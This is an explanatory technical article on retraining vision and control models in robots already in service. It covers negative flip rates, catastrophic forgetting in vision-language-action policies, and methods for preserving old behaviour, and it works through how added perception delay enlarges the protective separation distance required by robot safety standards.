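# Retraining vision and control models in robots already in service: effects on movement and reaction, and the validation needed before reuse

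## What does it mean to retrain a robot that is already at work?

Many robots in warehouses, factories, streets and homes use neural networks to interpret what their cameras record, and a growing number also use them to choose their movements. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Retraining means changing the parameters of a model already in use by training it further, or afresh, on new data. The robot's body and most of its software stay the same, but it may now recognise a carton it used to miss, grip a bottle from another side, or start braking for a person a fraction of a second later than before.

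The previous version is the model in service before the change, and the retrained version is the model meant to replace it. A regression is the loss of a correct or safe behaviour that the previous version had (the term is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name). A retrained model can improve on average and still contain regressions, because an average does not show which individual cases went from right to wrong. Engineers call those cases negative flips.

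### From camera image to movement

One example is a mobile warehouse arm, which has a jointed arm and a suction gripper on a wheeled base. It is driving down an aisle to fetch a carton when a worker steps out from between two shelves.

A camera on the base records an image. Software crops and rescales it and passes it to the perception model, a neural network that turns sensor data into detections such as "person, 2.1 metres away". Each detection has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software drops any that score below a decision threshold set by an engineer, say 0.5. The tracker compares the remaining detections with those from earlier images. It links detections in ten successive images into one person walking left at a certain speed, and it can keep track of that person when the perception model misses them in an occasional image. The planner uses the tracked objects, a map and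 the current task to compute a path and a speed. The motor controller turns the plan into electric current for the wheels and joints, and adjusts the current many times a second using sensors that measure how far each joint has turned.

Only the perception model in this chain has to be a neural network. The tracker, planner and controller may be conventional code. Retraining the perception model does not change that code, but it does change the input the code receives.

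Robots usually have a separate route to the brakes alongside the chain. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides robot software into three parts. A task loop selects what to do and checks whether it worked, a local control loop regulates motion and contact, and a protection path detects dangerous conditions and can limit or block movement within a specified time. The protection path may run on its own electronics. It carries out safety functions, meaning functions whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes close. Suppose a laser scanner with its own controller stops the warehouse arm. As long as the scanner covers where the worker stands, a worse perception model mostly causes delays and damaged cartons. If the stop depends on the perception model's output, retraining the model alters a safety function.

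A learned policy replaces the middle of the chain with one network that turns sensor data directly into motion commands, handling perception, tracking and planning internally. The large current ones are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a worded instruction. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. A visual encoder condenses the images into numerical features, and a language model combines these with the instruction and often with the robot's joint readings. An action decoder then produces the commands, frequently as a "chunk" of several future actions from a single observation. A lower-level motor controller still carries them out. An engineer can check whether the modular arm's software registered a person at 2.1 metres, but a VLA usually has no such record to check, so the engineer sees only the resulting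 movement.

Both designs run in a closed loop, meaning the robot's movement changes what its sensors record next. If the retrained arm swings slightly further left, its wrist camera records a different image, the model computes a different next action, and the difference may then shrink or grow. Stored images cannot reproduce this because the model's output doesn't affect the next image in the file. *Physical AI* gives the example of a policy that has higher accuracy on recorded data but can do worse on the robot because it acts on older observations or pauses between chunks.

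### Four ways to change a model in service

Retraining from scratch discards the old parameters and trains a new network, normally on the old data plus any collected since. The new network shares only training data with the old one, so it may make mistakes in quite different situations.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters and adjusts them on a smaller, more specific dataset. It may change all of them or only a small add-on module. This is the normal course with VLAs, whose vision and language parts come from expensive training on internet data that few robot operators could repeat. For the case of fitting a model to a new robot body, *Physical AI* writes the quantity that training should minimise as a sum of three terms:

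L = L_new + a · L_retain + b · L_reg

L_new is the error on the new data. L_retain is the error on data that represent what the model could already do, and L_reg is a penalty that limits unwanted changes to the parameters. The weights a and b set how much L_retain and L_reg count. If both weights are zero, nothing in the training preserves the earlier skills, and the network may lose them, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. According to the monograph, such a penalty does not guarantee that the robot will still handle objects as well as before.

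Robots can also be retrained while they work. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots performed eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea. The robots sent recordings of their attempts, including the moments when a person took over, to a central computer. That computer combined the recordings with older data, continued training, and sent the updated policy to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. Each experiment lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data, and the final policy reached an average score of 0.95 out of 1. Because the training took place on the central computer, "learning on the robot" is a loose description. The published algorithm has no test between a training step and a broadcast, so each new version was first tried on the working fleet, though people could intervene during an attempt. Whether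 such a robot counts as "self-evolving" under EU machinery law is a separate legal question.

Finally, an engineer can alter a model's outputs without training it, most commonly by compressing it. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer digits so that the model fits a smaller chip or runs faster, but the rounding shifts some outputs. Pruning removes parts of the network, and *Physical AI* warns that a rarely used part may be the one behind a rare but important recovery movement. A new camera, or the old one on a new bracket, changes the images the model receives. A different detection threshold changes what the rest of the software receives. If an engineer raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, the arm no longer slows for a person whom the model detects with a score of 0.55. None of these changes is retraining in the strict sense, but they often accompany it, because a new model may need compression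 before it fits the robot. A test of the uncompressed model is then not a test of the model the robot will run.

### Why operators retrain

The simplest reason to retrain a working robot is that it encounters things its training data could not include, such as packaging introduced after the data was collected. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) treats warehouse picking as an open-set problem, in which any product may turn up in any position.

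In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Liu, Li and colleagues at Amazon (2026) observe that a vision model often needs new images, annotation and training at each new site because camera mounting and surroundings vary. They try to avoid this repetition through better camera placement and choice of models, in experiments rather than a production deployment.

Warehouse fleets generate vast amounts of unlabelled data as they work. Yu, Talak and colleagues (2025) developed a way to improve a box-perception model from such data without manual annotation, described in *Box Pose and Shape Estimation and Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Warehouse Automation*. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned method for adjusting the grasp cut failures by 20% compared with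 a rule-based one over more than 2 million picks. That result compares learning with hand-written rules rather than a new model with an old one, but it indicates what an operator could gain from retraining.

Changes in lighting and layout can make a robot fail more often. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a laboratory arm that picks up fruit, with 20 trials per condition. Its policy succeeded in 70% of trials when conditions matched its training data. Success fell to 65% with a changed background (a difference of one trial), 55% with changed lighting, 40% with a new arrangement of the objects, and 25% with distracting objects on the table.

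Some failures call for a repair instead of new training. A loose camera mount also causes bad picks, and the fix is to tighten the mount and recalibrate. *Physical AI* points out that retraining on every deviation risks teaching the model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. After the next repair, the model would be compensating for a fault that no longer exists.

### One loop, step by step

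F4R is a current example of the full cycle from failure in use to a changed policy. It uses a single table-top arm with a two-finger gripper, one fixed camera and one on the wrist, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model as its policy.

Retraining begins with recognising the failure. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, goes through frames from both cameras in chronological order to find the earliest visible error. It records when the attempt went wrong, which objects and which part of the task were involved, and which features of the scene seem responsible. Yu and colleagues checked this step against human annotations of 80 recorded attempts. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if both the stage and the cause matched. The model got 69 right on the first try and 74 within two. Of the six it never resolved, four involved a slight shift of the camera's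 viewpoint and two a change of light. Both are common in a working building, so the diagnosis is weakest on some of the causes an operator would most want it to find.

The system then rebuilds the scene in simulation. A person scans the workspace once with a smartphone, which is the only step that needs human help, and the robot films the objects with its wrist camera. The policy would learn only that scene from a single reconstruction, so the software generates many variants. It changes the features identified in the diagnosis as causes of the failure and keeps the others fixed.

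Refining the policy takes two stages. First, the software adapts successful real movements to the simulated scenes and trains the policy on these together with the original real recordings. Reinforcement learning in simulation then rewards the policy for completing the task, while an extra term in the training objective penalises departures from the original real recordings. This term serves the same purpose as L_retain above. Without the real data in both stages, success was 85% instead of 93.75% under the original conditions, and 86.25% instead of 90% under the failure conditions.

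The arm then goes back to work with the new policy, and the next round of retraining uses any remaining or new failures. Across four tasks, one round raised the success rate from 62.5% to 93.75% under the original conditions and from 26.25% to 90% under those that had caused failures. A comparison policy that learned from an hour of human corrective demonstrations reached 91.25% and 71.25%, respectively. On bowl-stacking, three rounds raised the success rate under failure conditions from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%.

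These gains are large and probably real, but each task had only 20 trials per setting. The last improvement on the bowls amounts to one more success in twenty, and even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in seven. The reported measure is only whether the task succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the retrained arm reaches the cup faster or along a path nobody has seen before. In this loop, the check on the new policy comes after redeployment, which is acceptable when a regression means a dropped bowl.

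### One model, many robots

An operator with several hundred robots usually keeps one set of model parameters on a server, and every robot downloads it. Sometimes the model runs on the servers instead, and the robots download nothing. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots sent their camera images to a shared pool of cloud servers, which sent back chunks of actions. Other cloud computers kept training the shared policy on the fleet's successful attempts, and the servers used each update. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

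During the same experiment's 96-robot run, a local fault, such as a low battery or a lost network connection, interrupted some robot every 22 minutes on average. Fault-related downtime still took up only 1.3% of total robot time, because the other robots kept working. A fault in the shared policy, however, affects every robot. If the warehouse arm's retrained model fails to detect a person crouching behind a pallet, every arm that runs it has that gap as soon as it is updated. A situation that one robot encounters once a year occurs more than once a day in a fleet of five hundred. The VLA safety survey by Li and colleagues lists such correlated errors among the open problems of large fleets, along with "safety drift", in which updates degrade previously safe behaviour and nobody notices until something fails.

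Robots with identical parameters can still behave differently, because camera position, fingertip wear, controller settings and firmware vary between them. The same network may do well on most robots and badly on some. *Physical AI* therefore treats the whole compatible configuration as the thing to validate and release: the parameters, the image preprocessing, the units and scaling of the actions, the controller code, the firmware, the supported hardware and each robot's own calibration. It recommends starting with a small, supervised part of the fleet and reporting results separately for each configuration, since the fleet average can improve even when performance gets worse on one revision of the gripper.

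## Why can a better model fail where the old one succeeded?

Accuracy is the share of test images a model gets right, regardless of which images they are. An engineer needs a separate measure to count the negative flips an update has caused.

### Counting the new errors

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced such a measure, the negative flip rate (NFR). Both versions classify the same N test images, and the NFR is the share that the previous version got right and the retrained version gets wrong:

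NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1(new_i ≠ y_i and old_i = y_i)

Here y_i is the correct label of image i, and old_i and new_i are the old and new versions' answers for that image. The term 1(...) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the negative flips.

Suppose a team tests both versions on 10,000 images of people. The previous version gets 9,500 right and the retrained version 9,650, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96.5%. But 200 of the retrained version's 350 errors are new:

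| | Retrained version right | Retrained version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Previous version wrong | 350 | 150 |

The NFR is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The gain in accuracy is the 350 corrected errors minus the 200 new ones, or 150 fewer errors. A retrained version that corrected 150 errors and added none would have the same accuracy, so a team cannot tell from the two accuracy figures which version it has.

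The effect of the 200 negative flips depends heavily on who is in those images. Suppose the test set has 400 images of crouching people, the previous version got 360 of them right, and 160 of the negative flips are in this group. If the retrained version corrects none of the old errors on crouching people, its accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, while its accuracy on everyone else rises from about 95% to 98%. Warehouse workers crouch to reach a bottom shelf or pick up something they dropped, so the robot will encounter the posture on which the model has become much less accurate. Whether a missed detection also delays the robot's stop depends on the tracker, the planner and the protection path.

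Yan and colleagues measured the rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, after several kinds of update:

| What changed between the versions | Error rate, previous → new | NFR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the training run | 30.2% → 30.3% | 6.4% |
| A larger network of the same type | 30.2% → 25.9% | 4.9% |
| A larger network of another type | 30.2% → 22.9% | 4.0% |
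| Twice as many training images per category | 28.6% → 23.7% | 4.0% |
| 500 more categories to tell apart | 19.3% → 23.7% | 8.1% |

In the second row, accuracy improved by 4.4 percentage points while 4.9% of the images went from right to wrong. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is much harder than detecting people and produces many more errors to begin with, so the same rates would be alarming in a person detector. To compare tasks, Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by the rate expected if the two versions made their errors independently, which is the previous version's accuracy times the new version's error rate. For the updates in the table, the result is between 19% and 42%, well below 100%, because networks trained on the same data share many of their errors. The worked example comes to 60%, so it is on the pessimistic side. At 30%, the retrained version would have about 100 new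 errors instead of 200.

Unlike these classifiers, a robot's detector also has to locate the person. To count flips in a detector, a team first has to define a correct detection, for instance a box that overlaps the person enough and scores above the decision threshold. A flip can then occur because the score drops or the box shifts.

### Where the new errors come from

A classifier draws a boundary between the images it labels "person" and those it does not. Retraining moves this boundary to wherever the total error on the training data is lowest. If the threshold is 0.5 and a crouching worker's score falls from 0.56 to 0.47 after retraining, the model no longer labels the worker "person". The usual training objective penalises this error no more than any other, so improvements on other images can outweigh it. Yan and colleagues found that images whose labels flipped had higher estimated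 uncertainty than the rest, but not by enough to separate the two groups, so a team can't use uncertainty alone to list in advance which images will flip.

The mix of training data also affects where the boundary ends up. Suppose 4% of the old training images show crouching people, and a team doubles the set with images from an aisle where everybody stands. Crouching people now appear in 2% of the images, so errors on them count half as much in the average. Adding new categories can do more damage, since the model can then assign an image to a new category instead of an old one. This may be why the last update in the table above has the highest flip rate.

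Some flips come from randomness in training rather than from the new data. Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order. Yan and colleagues compared two large networks that differed only in their starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences divide evenly, replacing one network with the other produces an NFR of 5.2% with no change in accuracy. A team that repeats a training run therefore gets a model with different errors, and the first model's test results do not apply to it.

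Starting from the same parameters reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Yan and colleagues twice fine-tuned the same ImageNet-pretrained network to recognise plant and animal species, and 7.8% of the test images were classified correctly by the first version but wrongly by the second. Some images still went from right to wrong when they fine-tuned a new version directly from the previous one's parameters.

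A new model can also classify an image as correctly as the old one did but be easier to fool with an altered copy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studied this with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause an error. It counts a "robustness negative flip" when an attack using only permitted alterations to an image fails against the previous version but succeeds against the new one. The test used seven published models built to resist such attacks, 2,000 small pictures in ten categories, and alterations of at most 8/255 (about 3%) of each colour value's range. Even when the new model was more robust on average, the attack fooled it on some pictures where it had failed against the old model.

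Few pictures showed both kinds of flip. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore miss nearly all the robustness flips, because the new model still classifies the unaltered pictures correctly. An attacker searches for the worst possible alteration, so the rates should not be applied to untargeted disturbances such as dust on a lens or low sun through a loading door. The same mechanism is plausible there, though, because if the boundary now lies closer to an image, a smaller disturbance is enough to push the image across it.

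### Do robot policies forget?

A learned policy can lose a whole skill through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes parameters needed for an older one. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how badly this affects VLAs.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated experiments on LIBERO, a set of benchmark tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a named grocery item in a basket or turning on a stove. The researchers trained two VLAs of about three billion parameters each, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on ten tasks in succession, and repeated this for four sets of tasks. For comparison, they trained three small policies with 15 to 26 million parameters and no earlier robot training.

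All of these policies were trained with experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training on a new one. The store held 1,000 recorded time steps per earlier task, or 15 to 20% of that task's data, and supplied half of each training batch. Liu, Kim and colleagues measured how much success on a task changed after the policy had learned it, averaged over all later stages of training. π0 gained 1.6 percentage points and GR00T lost 2.7, while the small policies lost 13 to 25. Average success rates were 77% for π0, 92% for GR00T and 51 to 70% for the small policies. These rates must have been measured soon after the policy learned each task, since they are just as high in experiments where the policy later forgot nearly everything.

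In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used two real six-jointed PiPER-X arms with grippers and four cameras. Their policy, π0.5, is a 2.7-billion-parameter model from the same family as π0. It learned five one-armed tasks in sequence (stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box) from 500 human demonstrations each. It learned five two-armed tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a bag, in a separate sequence from 300 demonstrations each. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps, so the scores are not success rates.

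With plain sequential fine-tuning, which uses only the current task's data, the policy scored 85 on the last one-armed task but 20, 0, 20 and 32 on the four earlier ones. Its scores on those four had fallen by an average of 81 points since it learned them, and its scores on the earlier two-armed tasks fell by an average of 69. With replay, the final average score was 97.2 in both the one-armed and two-armed sequences.

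Set side by side, the results conflict much less than the papers' headline findings:

| | Simulated arm | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | π0 and GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 |
| Tasks in sequence | Ten, in each of four sets | Five one-armed; five two-armed |
| Loss on earlier tasks without replay | 56 to 76 points (two of the sets) | 81 and 69 points |
| Old data in the main replay store | 15 to 20% of every earlier task | 20% of one task's demonstrations, shared among all earlier tasks |
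| Change on earlier tasks with replay | Between a gain of 7 and a loss of 6 points | Gains of 1.5 and 1.9 points |
| Performance with replay | 77% and 92% success | Average score of 97.2 out of 100 |

In both studies, forgetting was severe without replay and nearly disappeared with enough of it. The "surprising resistance" to forgetting depends on combining a pretrained model with stored old data, so an operator who fine-tunes a VLA on new data alone should expect it to lose earlier skills.

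Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that forgetting is worse in reality than simulation suggests, for three reasons. LIBERO's tasks resemble one another and use a single arm, so learning one disturbs the others less. Pretraining may have included benchmark data, which the models may be reproducing. And simulation studies often scale the robot's movements using data from all tasks, some of which an operator would not have yet. All three are reasonable, but the experiments do not separate their effects. The remaining gap in the table could also come from the different scoring, or from chance, since the study used a single random seed.

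How much old data is enough depends on the tasks. When Liu, Kim and colleagues cut the store to 2% of each task's data, π0 lost an average of 12 points and GR00T 18 across three of the sets, compared with 46 to 52 for the small policies. On the fourth and most varied set, GR00T lost 53. At 0.2%, the two VLAs lost 58 and 75 points across the three sets. On the real arms, the smallest store works out at one demonstration per earlier task, and the loss was only 9 points. One demonstration filmed at 30 images a second contains many more time steps than the ten per task in the smallest simulated store, which helps explain the smaller loss.

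Training must also replay stored examples often enough. On the real arms, replay in 5% of training steps left a loss of 21 points, while replay in 20% removed it. At 50%, the policy retained old tasks best but had more trouble learning new ones. In a sequence that alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, learning a one-armed task taught the policy to keep the other arm still, which damaged its two-armed skills. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues raised replay to 30% of steps and drew two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones. The average loss over all ten tasks was then 2.7 points.

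A forgotten skill may be quick to restore. In simulation, π0 regained its best performance on a task after 6 to 11% of the original training steps, whereas a small policy usually needed more steps than the first time. This recovery involved retraining on the old task's full data, so the operator needs to have kept that data and to notice that the skill is missing.

### When the scaling changes

The third argument of Zhu and colleagues, about scaling, turned out to matter in its own right. A policy does not output joint angles directly. Its output is a number that the software converts into a physical movement, using the range of movements in the training data. In Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, a follow-up by much the same group, the conversion for each part of the command is essentially:

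scaled value = 2 · (movement − low) / (high − low) − 1

"Low" and "high" are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in a reference dataset. If they are −10 and +10 degrees, an output of 0.5 turns the joint by 5 degrees. If the software adopts a range of −4 to +4 degrees from a new dataset, the same output turns the joint by 2 degrees, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

Hong and colleagues kept the amount of replay fixed and compared five ways of choosing the range on the same ten tasks, with two orders for each set of five. Average final scores varied from 25.9 to 95.3. The lowest came from training each task with its own range but running every task with the range of the first. Recomputing the range at each stage gave 59.0, with an average loss of 23 points on earlier tasks. The highest came from setting the range once, from eight recorded movements chosen to cover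 what the robot would need.

These experiments also qualify the good replay result on the real arms, which used the first task's range throughout. With bowl-stacking first, the one-armed tasks reached 97.2. With button-pressing first, they reached only 45.7 under the same replay settings, even though the policy had forgotten almost nothing. It had failed to learn the later tasks properly because the movements for pressing a button cover too narrow a range, so a low forgetting figure is reassuring only if the policy also performs well.

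### Training methods that preserve old behaviour

Replay preserves skills better than it preserves correct results on individual cases. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) retrained text classifiers on some new data plus all of the old data, the equivalent of replaying everything. On three datasets (requests to a voice assistant, banking questions and news articles), accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points, but 3.0% to 3.4% of test cases still flipped from right to wrong. Replaying only a small random sample also leaves few examples of rare cases. If 400 of 10,000 old images show crouching people, a 2% sample contains about eight of them.

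Distillation instead trains the new version to imitate the outputs of the previous one. Plain distillation copies the old errors along with the correct answers, so Yan and colleagues developed "focal distillation", which gives extra weight to the cases the previous version got right. For each training image it adds this penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = (a + b · 1(old_i = y_i)) · D_i

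D_i measures how far apart the two versions' raw outputs are for image i. The weight a applies to every image, and b applies only to images that the previous version classified correctly. With a = 1 and b = 5, the NFR between two training runs of the same network fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. With b = 0, which is plain distillation, the NFR was 3.9%. Raising b to 20 removed the benefit, as the NFR was 6.9% and the error rate 33.6%.

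Focal distillation sacrifices more accuracy when the update brings a real improvement. In one test, Yan and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one and enlarged the training data, which cut the error rate from 35.3% to 23.8%. Focal distillation reduced the NFR from 3.6% to 2.4%, but the error rate then fell only to 27.9%. Avoiding roughly one flip per hundred images therefore meant losing about a third of the improvement, which may be worthwhile if the flips are missed people but not if they are mislabelled cartons. Distillation also helped little when the new version had to learn 500 additional categories, reducing the NFR from 8.1% to between 7.1% and 7.4%. Angioni and colleagues extended the method to altered images and also report fewer robustness flips.

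Weight interpolation is simpler. After fine-tuning, an engineer blends the parameters of the two versions:

blended = α · old + (1 − α) · new

The result is the retrained version at α = 0 and the previous one at α = 1. Schumann and colleagues looked for a value in between that keeps the improved accuracy but gets fewer previously correct answers wrong. On the voice-assistant requests, the NFR fell from 3.3% with ordinary retraining to 1.4%, with accuracy unchanged at 83.4%. The engineer can choose α after training, and the blended network runs as fast as either original.

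The method works only if the new version started from the old one's parameters. When Schumann and colleagues blended the previous version with one they had trained separately, starting from the original pretrained model, accuracy collapsed at most blending ratios. A team that retrains from scratch therefore cannot use the method in this form. The method also didn't help when the update added a fourth category to the news classifier, where the NFR was 3.6%, against 3.5% with ordinary retraining. All these experiments used text classifiers, so its effect on a person detector or a robot arm would need separate tests.

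Ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs the software averages, had the lowest NFR in Yan and colleagues' same-network comparison. The rate was 1.7% with 16 networks in each of the old and new groups. Averaging cancels out much of the random variation between training runs, but it takes 16 times the computation, which few robots could finish within their reaction time.

None of these methods brought the flip rate to zero, and none distinguishes a crouching worker from a carton unless an engineer makes it do so. One way may be to replay images of people in rare postures more often, as Zhu and colleagues did with the most fragile skills in the two-armed tasks. The team would first have to compare the two versions of the model image by image to find the fragile cases.

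## How does a change in what the robot sees change how it moves?

A negative flip affects the robot's movement only if the code that receives the model's output reacts to it. In the modular warehouse arm, the tracker and planner still follow their old rules, but the list of objects they receive from the retrained model may omit some people, give different positions for some objects, or arrive a little later.

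Most differences in the list of detected objects do not affect how well the robot responds. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same object detector on street images at a low and a high resolution and gave both results to a simple braking controller, which could keep its speed, slow down or brake hard. On 3,376 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the higher resolution made the controller's response better or worse in only 273 cases, or 8%.

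### From detections to movement

If a warehouse robot arm's retrained model misses a worker who steps out from between the shelves, the planner keeps the arm at full speed. The model may detect the worker a few images later, but by then the gap is smaller and the arm has to brake harder to stop in time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this extra effort to judge how serious a missed object is for a car.

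The tracker can bridge only short gaps in detection. Suppose it drops a person after five missed images in a row. If a model misses 10% of images at random, the chance that any given five in a row are all misses is 1 in 100,000. A retrained model that misses only 4% can still lose people more often if its misses come in runs of twelve, for instance whenever someone bends down, because the tracker drops the person during every run.

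False detections can make a robot brake unnecessarily. A retrained model may label a hanging jacket or a reflection in plastic wrapping as a person, and the planner then brakes as it would for a real person.

A correct detection in the wrong place also changes the movement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells in which the arm's speed depends on the distance d to the nearest person. The arm stops when d is below an inner boundary d0 and runs at full speed when d is above an outer boundary d1. Between the two, its speed rises in a straight line:

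speed = full speed · (d − d0) / (d1 − d0)

With boundaries at 1 and 2 metres, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away. Those cells measure d with a laser scanner. If a perception model estimated d instead, and retraining shifted the estimate from 1.5 to 1.7 metres, the arm would run at 70% of full speed even though the person was no further away.

The tracker calculates a person's velocity from the change in position between images, so errors that vary do more harm than errors that stay the same. A model that places a motionless person 10 cm too far away in every image causes no velocity error. A retrained model whose error alternates between 2 cm too far and 2 cm too near has only a fifth of the position error, but at 30 images a second its 4 cm jumps amount to a speed of 1.2 m/s. The planner may then make the robot swerve or brake for someone who is standing still. Averaging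 over more images removes most of this false motion but makes the tracker slower to detect a real change of direction.

Retraining can also change the scale of the confidence scores. Suppose real people now score 0.1 lower and false detections 0.2 lower. The new model separates the two better, but if the decision threshold stays at 0.5, the software discards detections of people who used to score between 0.5 and 0.6.

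A larger network usually takes longer to process an image, so the planner acts on an older picture of the aisle, even if every detection is correct.

### What a delay costs in distance

A robot that shares its workspace with people can use speed and separation monitoring, which means that it slows down or stops before a person can reach it. The protective separation distance is the gap that must remain for the robot to stop in time. A formula for it appeared in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) has since moved most of that specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, in which a binding annex, Annex L, covers the separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the specification's formula as:

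S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In this example, a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed the specification prescribes when no sensor measures how fast people are moving. The arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. With the previous version of the model, it reacts within 0.10 seconds, then needs 0.30 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The retrained version takes 0.08 seconds longer to compute. It also produces more false detections, so an engineer makes the software wait for two more images before it confirms a person. At 30 images a second, this adds another 0.067 seconds, and the reaction time rises to 0.247 seconds.

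| Term | Meaning | Previous version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.547 = 0.87 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers during its reaction time | 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.247 = 0.25 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection, plus the uncertainty in the person's and the robot's positions | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
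| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.47 m |

The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so the extra 147 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.38 metres to the distance needed between them. A worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) implies the same combined speed, since 60 milliseconds of delay adds 0.156 metres. Weaker braking adds 0.70 metres in that example, so worn brakes can matter more than a slower model.

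Fast arms are more sensitive to delay. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an arm with proximity sensors, a top speed of 5 m/s and a reaction time of 4 milliseconds. It needs a separation of 0.236 metres from a person, before allowances for the person's position and for intrusion into the sensing field. An extra 147 milliseconds of reaction time would raise this to 1.2 metres.

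If the configured distance in the example stays at 1.09 metres, the robot stops too late. A person who keeps walking at 1.6 m/s reaches the arm about a tenth of a second before it stops, while it is still moving at roughly 0.34 m/s. This calculation assumes, as *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does, that the robot keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes evenly. It also treats the 0.20 metres of allowances as free space, so contact could happen even sooner.

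The operator can lower the speed instead of increasing the distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to find the highest permissible speed at a given distance. At 1.09 metres, the slower reaction cuts that speed from 1.0 to 0.61 m/s. A team that retrains a model to make the robot more productive may therefore have to run the robot more slowly near people.

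ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from the movement of a mobile base, or workplaces open to the public. For a moving vehicle, *Firefly*, a paper on a thermal sensor that detects people, adds the distance travelled during the sensor delay to the braking distance. A forklift that needs 2.2 metres to brake from 5 km/h must detect a person from 2.4 metres away if the sensor delay is 140 milliseconds. Another 147 milliseconds of delay would add 0.2 metres. This calculation leaves out the person's own movement, so it is less conservative than the formula for robot arms.

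Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions and found that the newer one requires the instruction handbook to state the response time of every safety function. If the perception model is part of such a function, replacing it with a slower version makes the stated response time wrong.

### What goes into the reaction time

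Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured how long a robot arm took to respond when using each of several neural networks that locate people near it. This delay was the total time to capture an image, run the network, calculate the person's position in space and reduce the robot's speed. To measure it, they had the robot's controller switch on a light bulb, and the robot slowed down once the software had found the flash and processed the image. They ran each test for 300 seconds and kept the longest delay, which occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the steps then ran twice.

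The formula needs the longest delay, because a distance based on the average would be too short whenever processing took longer than average. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise calls average latency insufficient for safety-relevant functions. A retrained model can have the same average delay as the old one but a longer maximum, for example if it outputs many more candidate boxes in a crowded aisle and the software must sort through them.

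A light bulb shows how fast the software runs, but not how long the model takes to detect a person. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) includes this detection delay in the reaction-time budget and notes that it can vary significantly with the model's accuracy and threshold. For the model whose accuracy on crouching people fell from 90% to 50%, suppose the software needs three detections in a row to confirm a person, and each image is an independent attempt. Confirming a crouching worker then takes 3.7 images on average with the previous version and 14 with the retrained one. At 30 images a second, the difference is about a third of a second, or 0.9 metres of separation, even though the retrained version runs no slower than the previous one.

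In practice, detection attempts aren't independent, because a model that misses a person in one image will probably miss them in the next, almost identical image. The robot may confirm some crouching workers almost at once and others only when they stand up, rather than confirming each one after half a second. A fixed addition to the separation distance can't cover a delay that lasts until the worker stands up.

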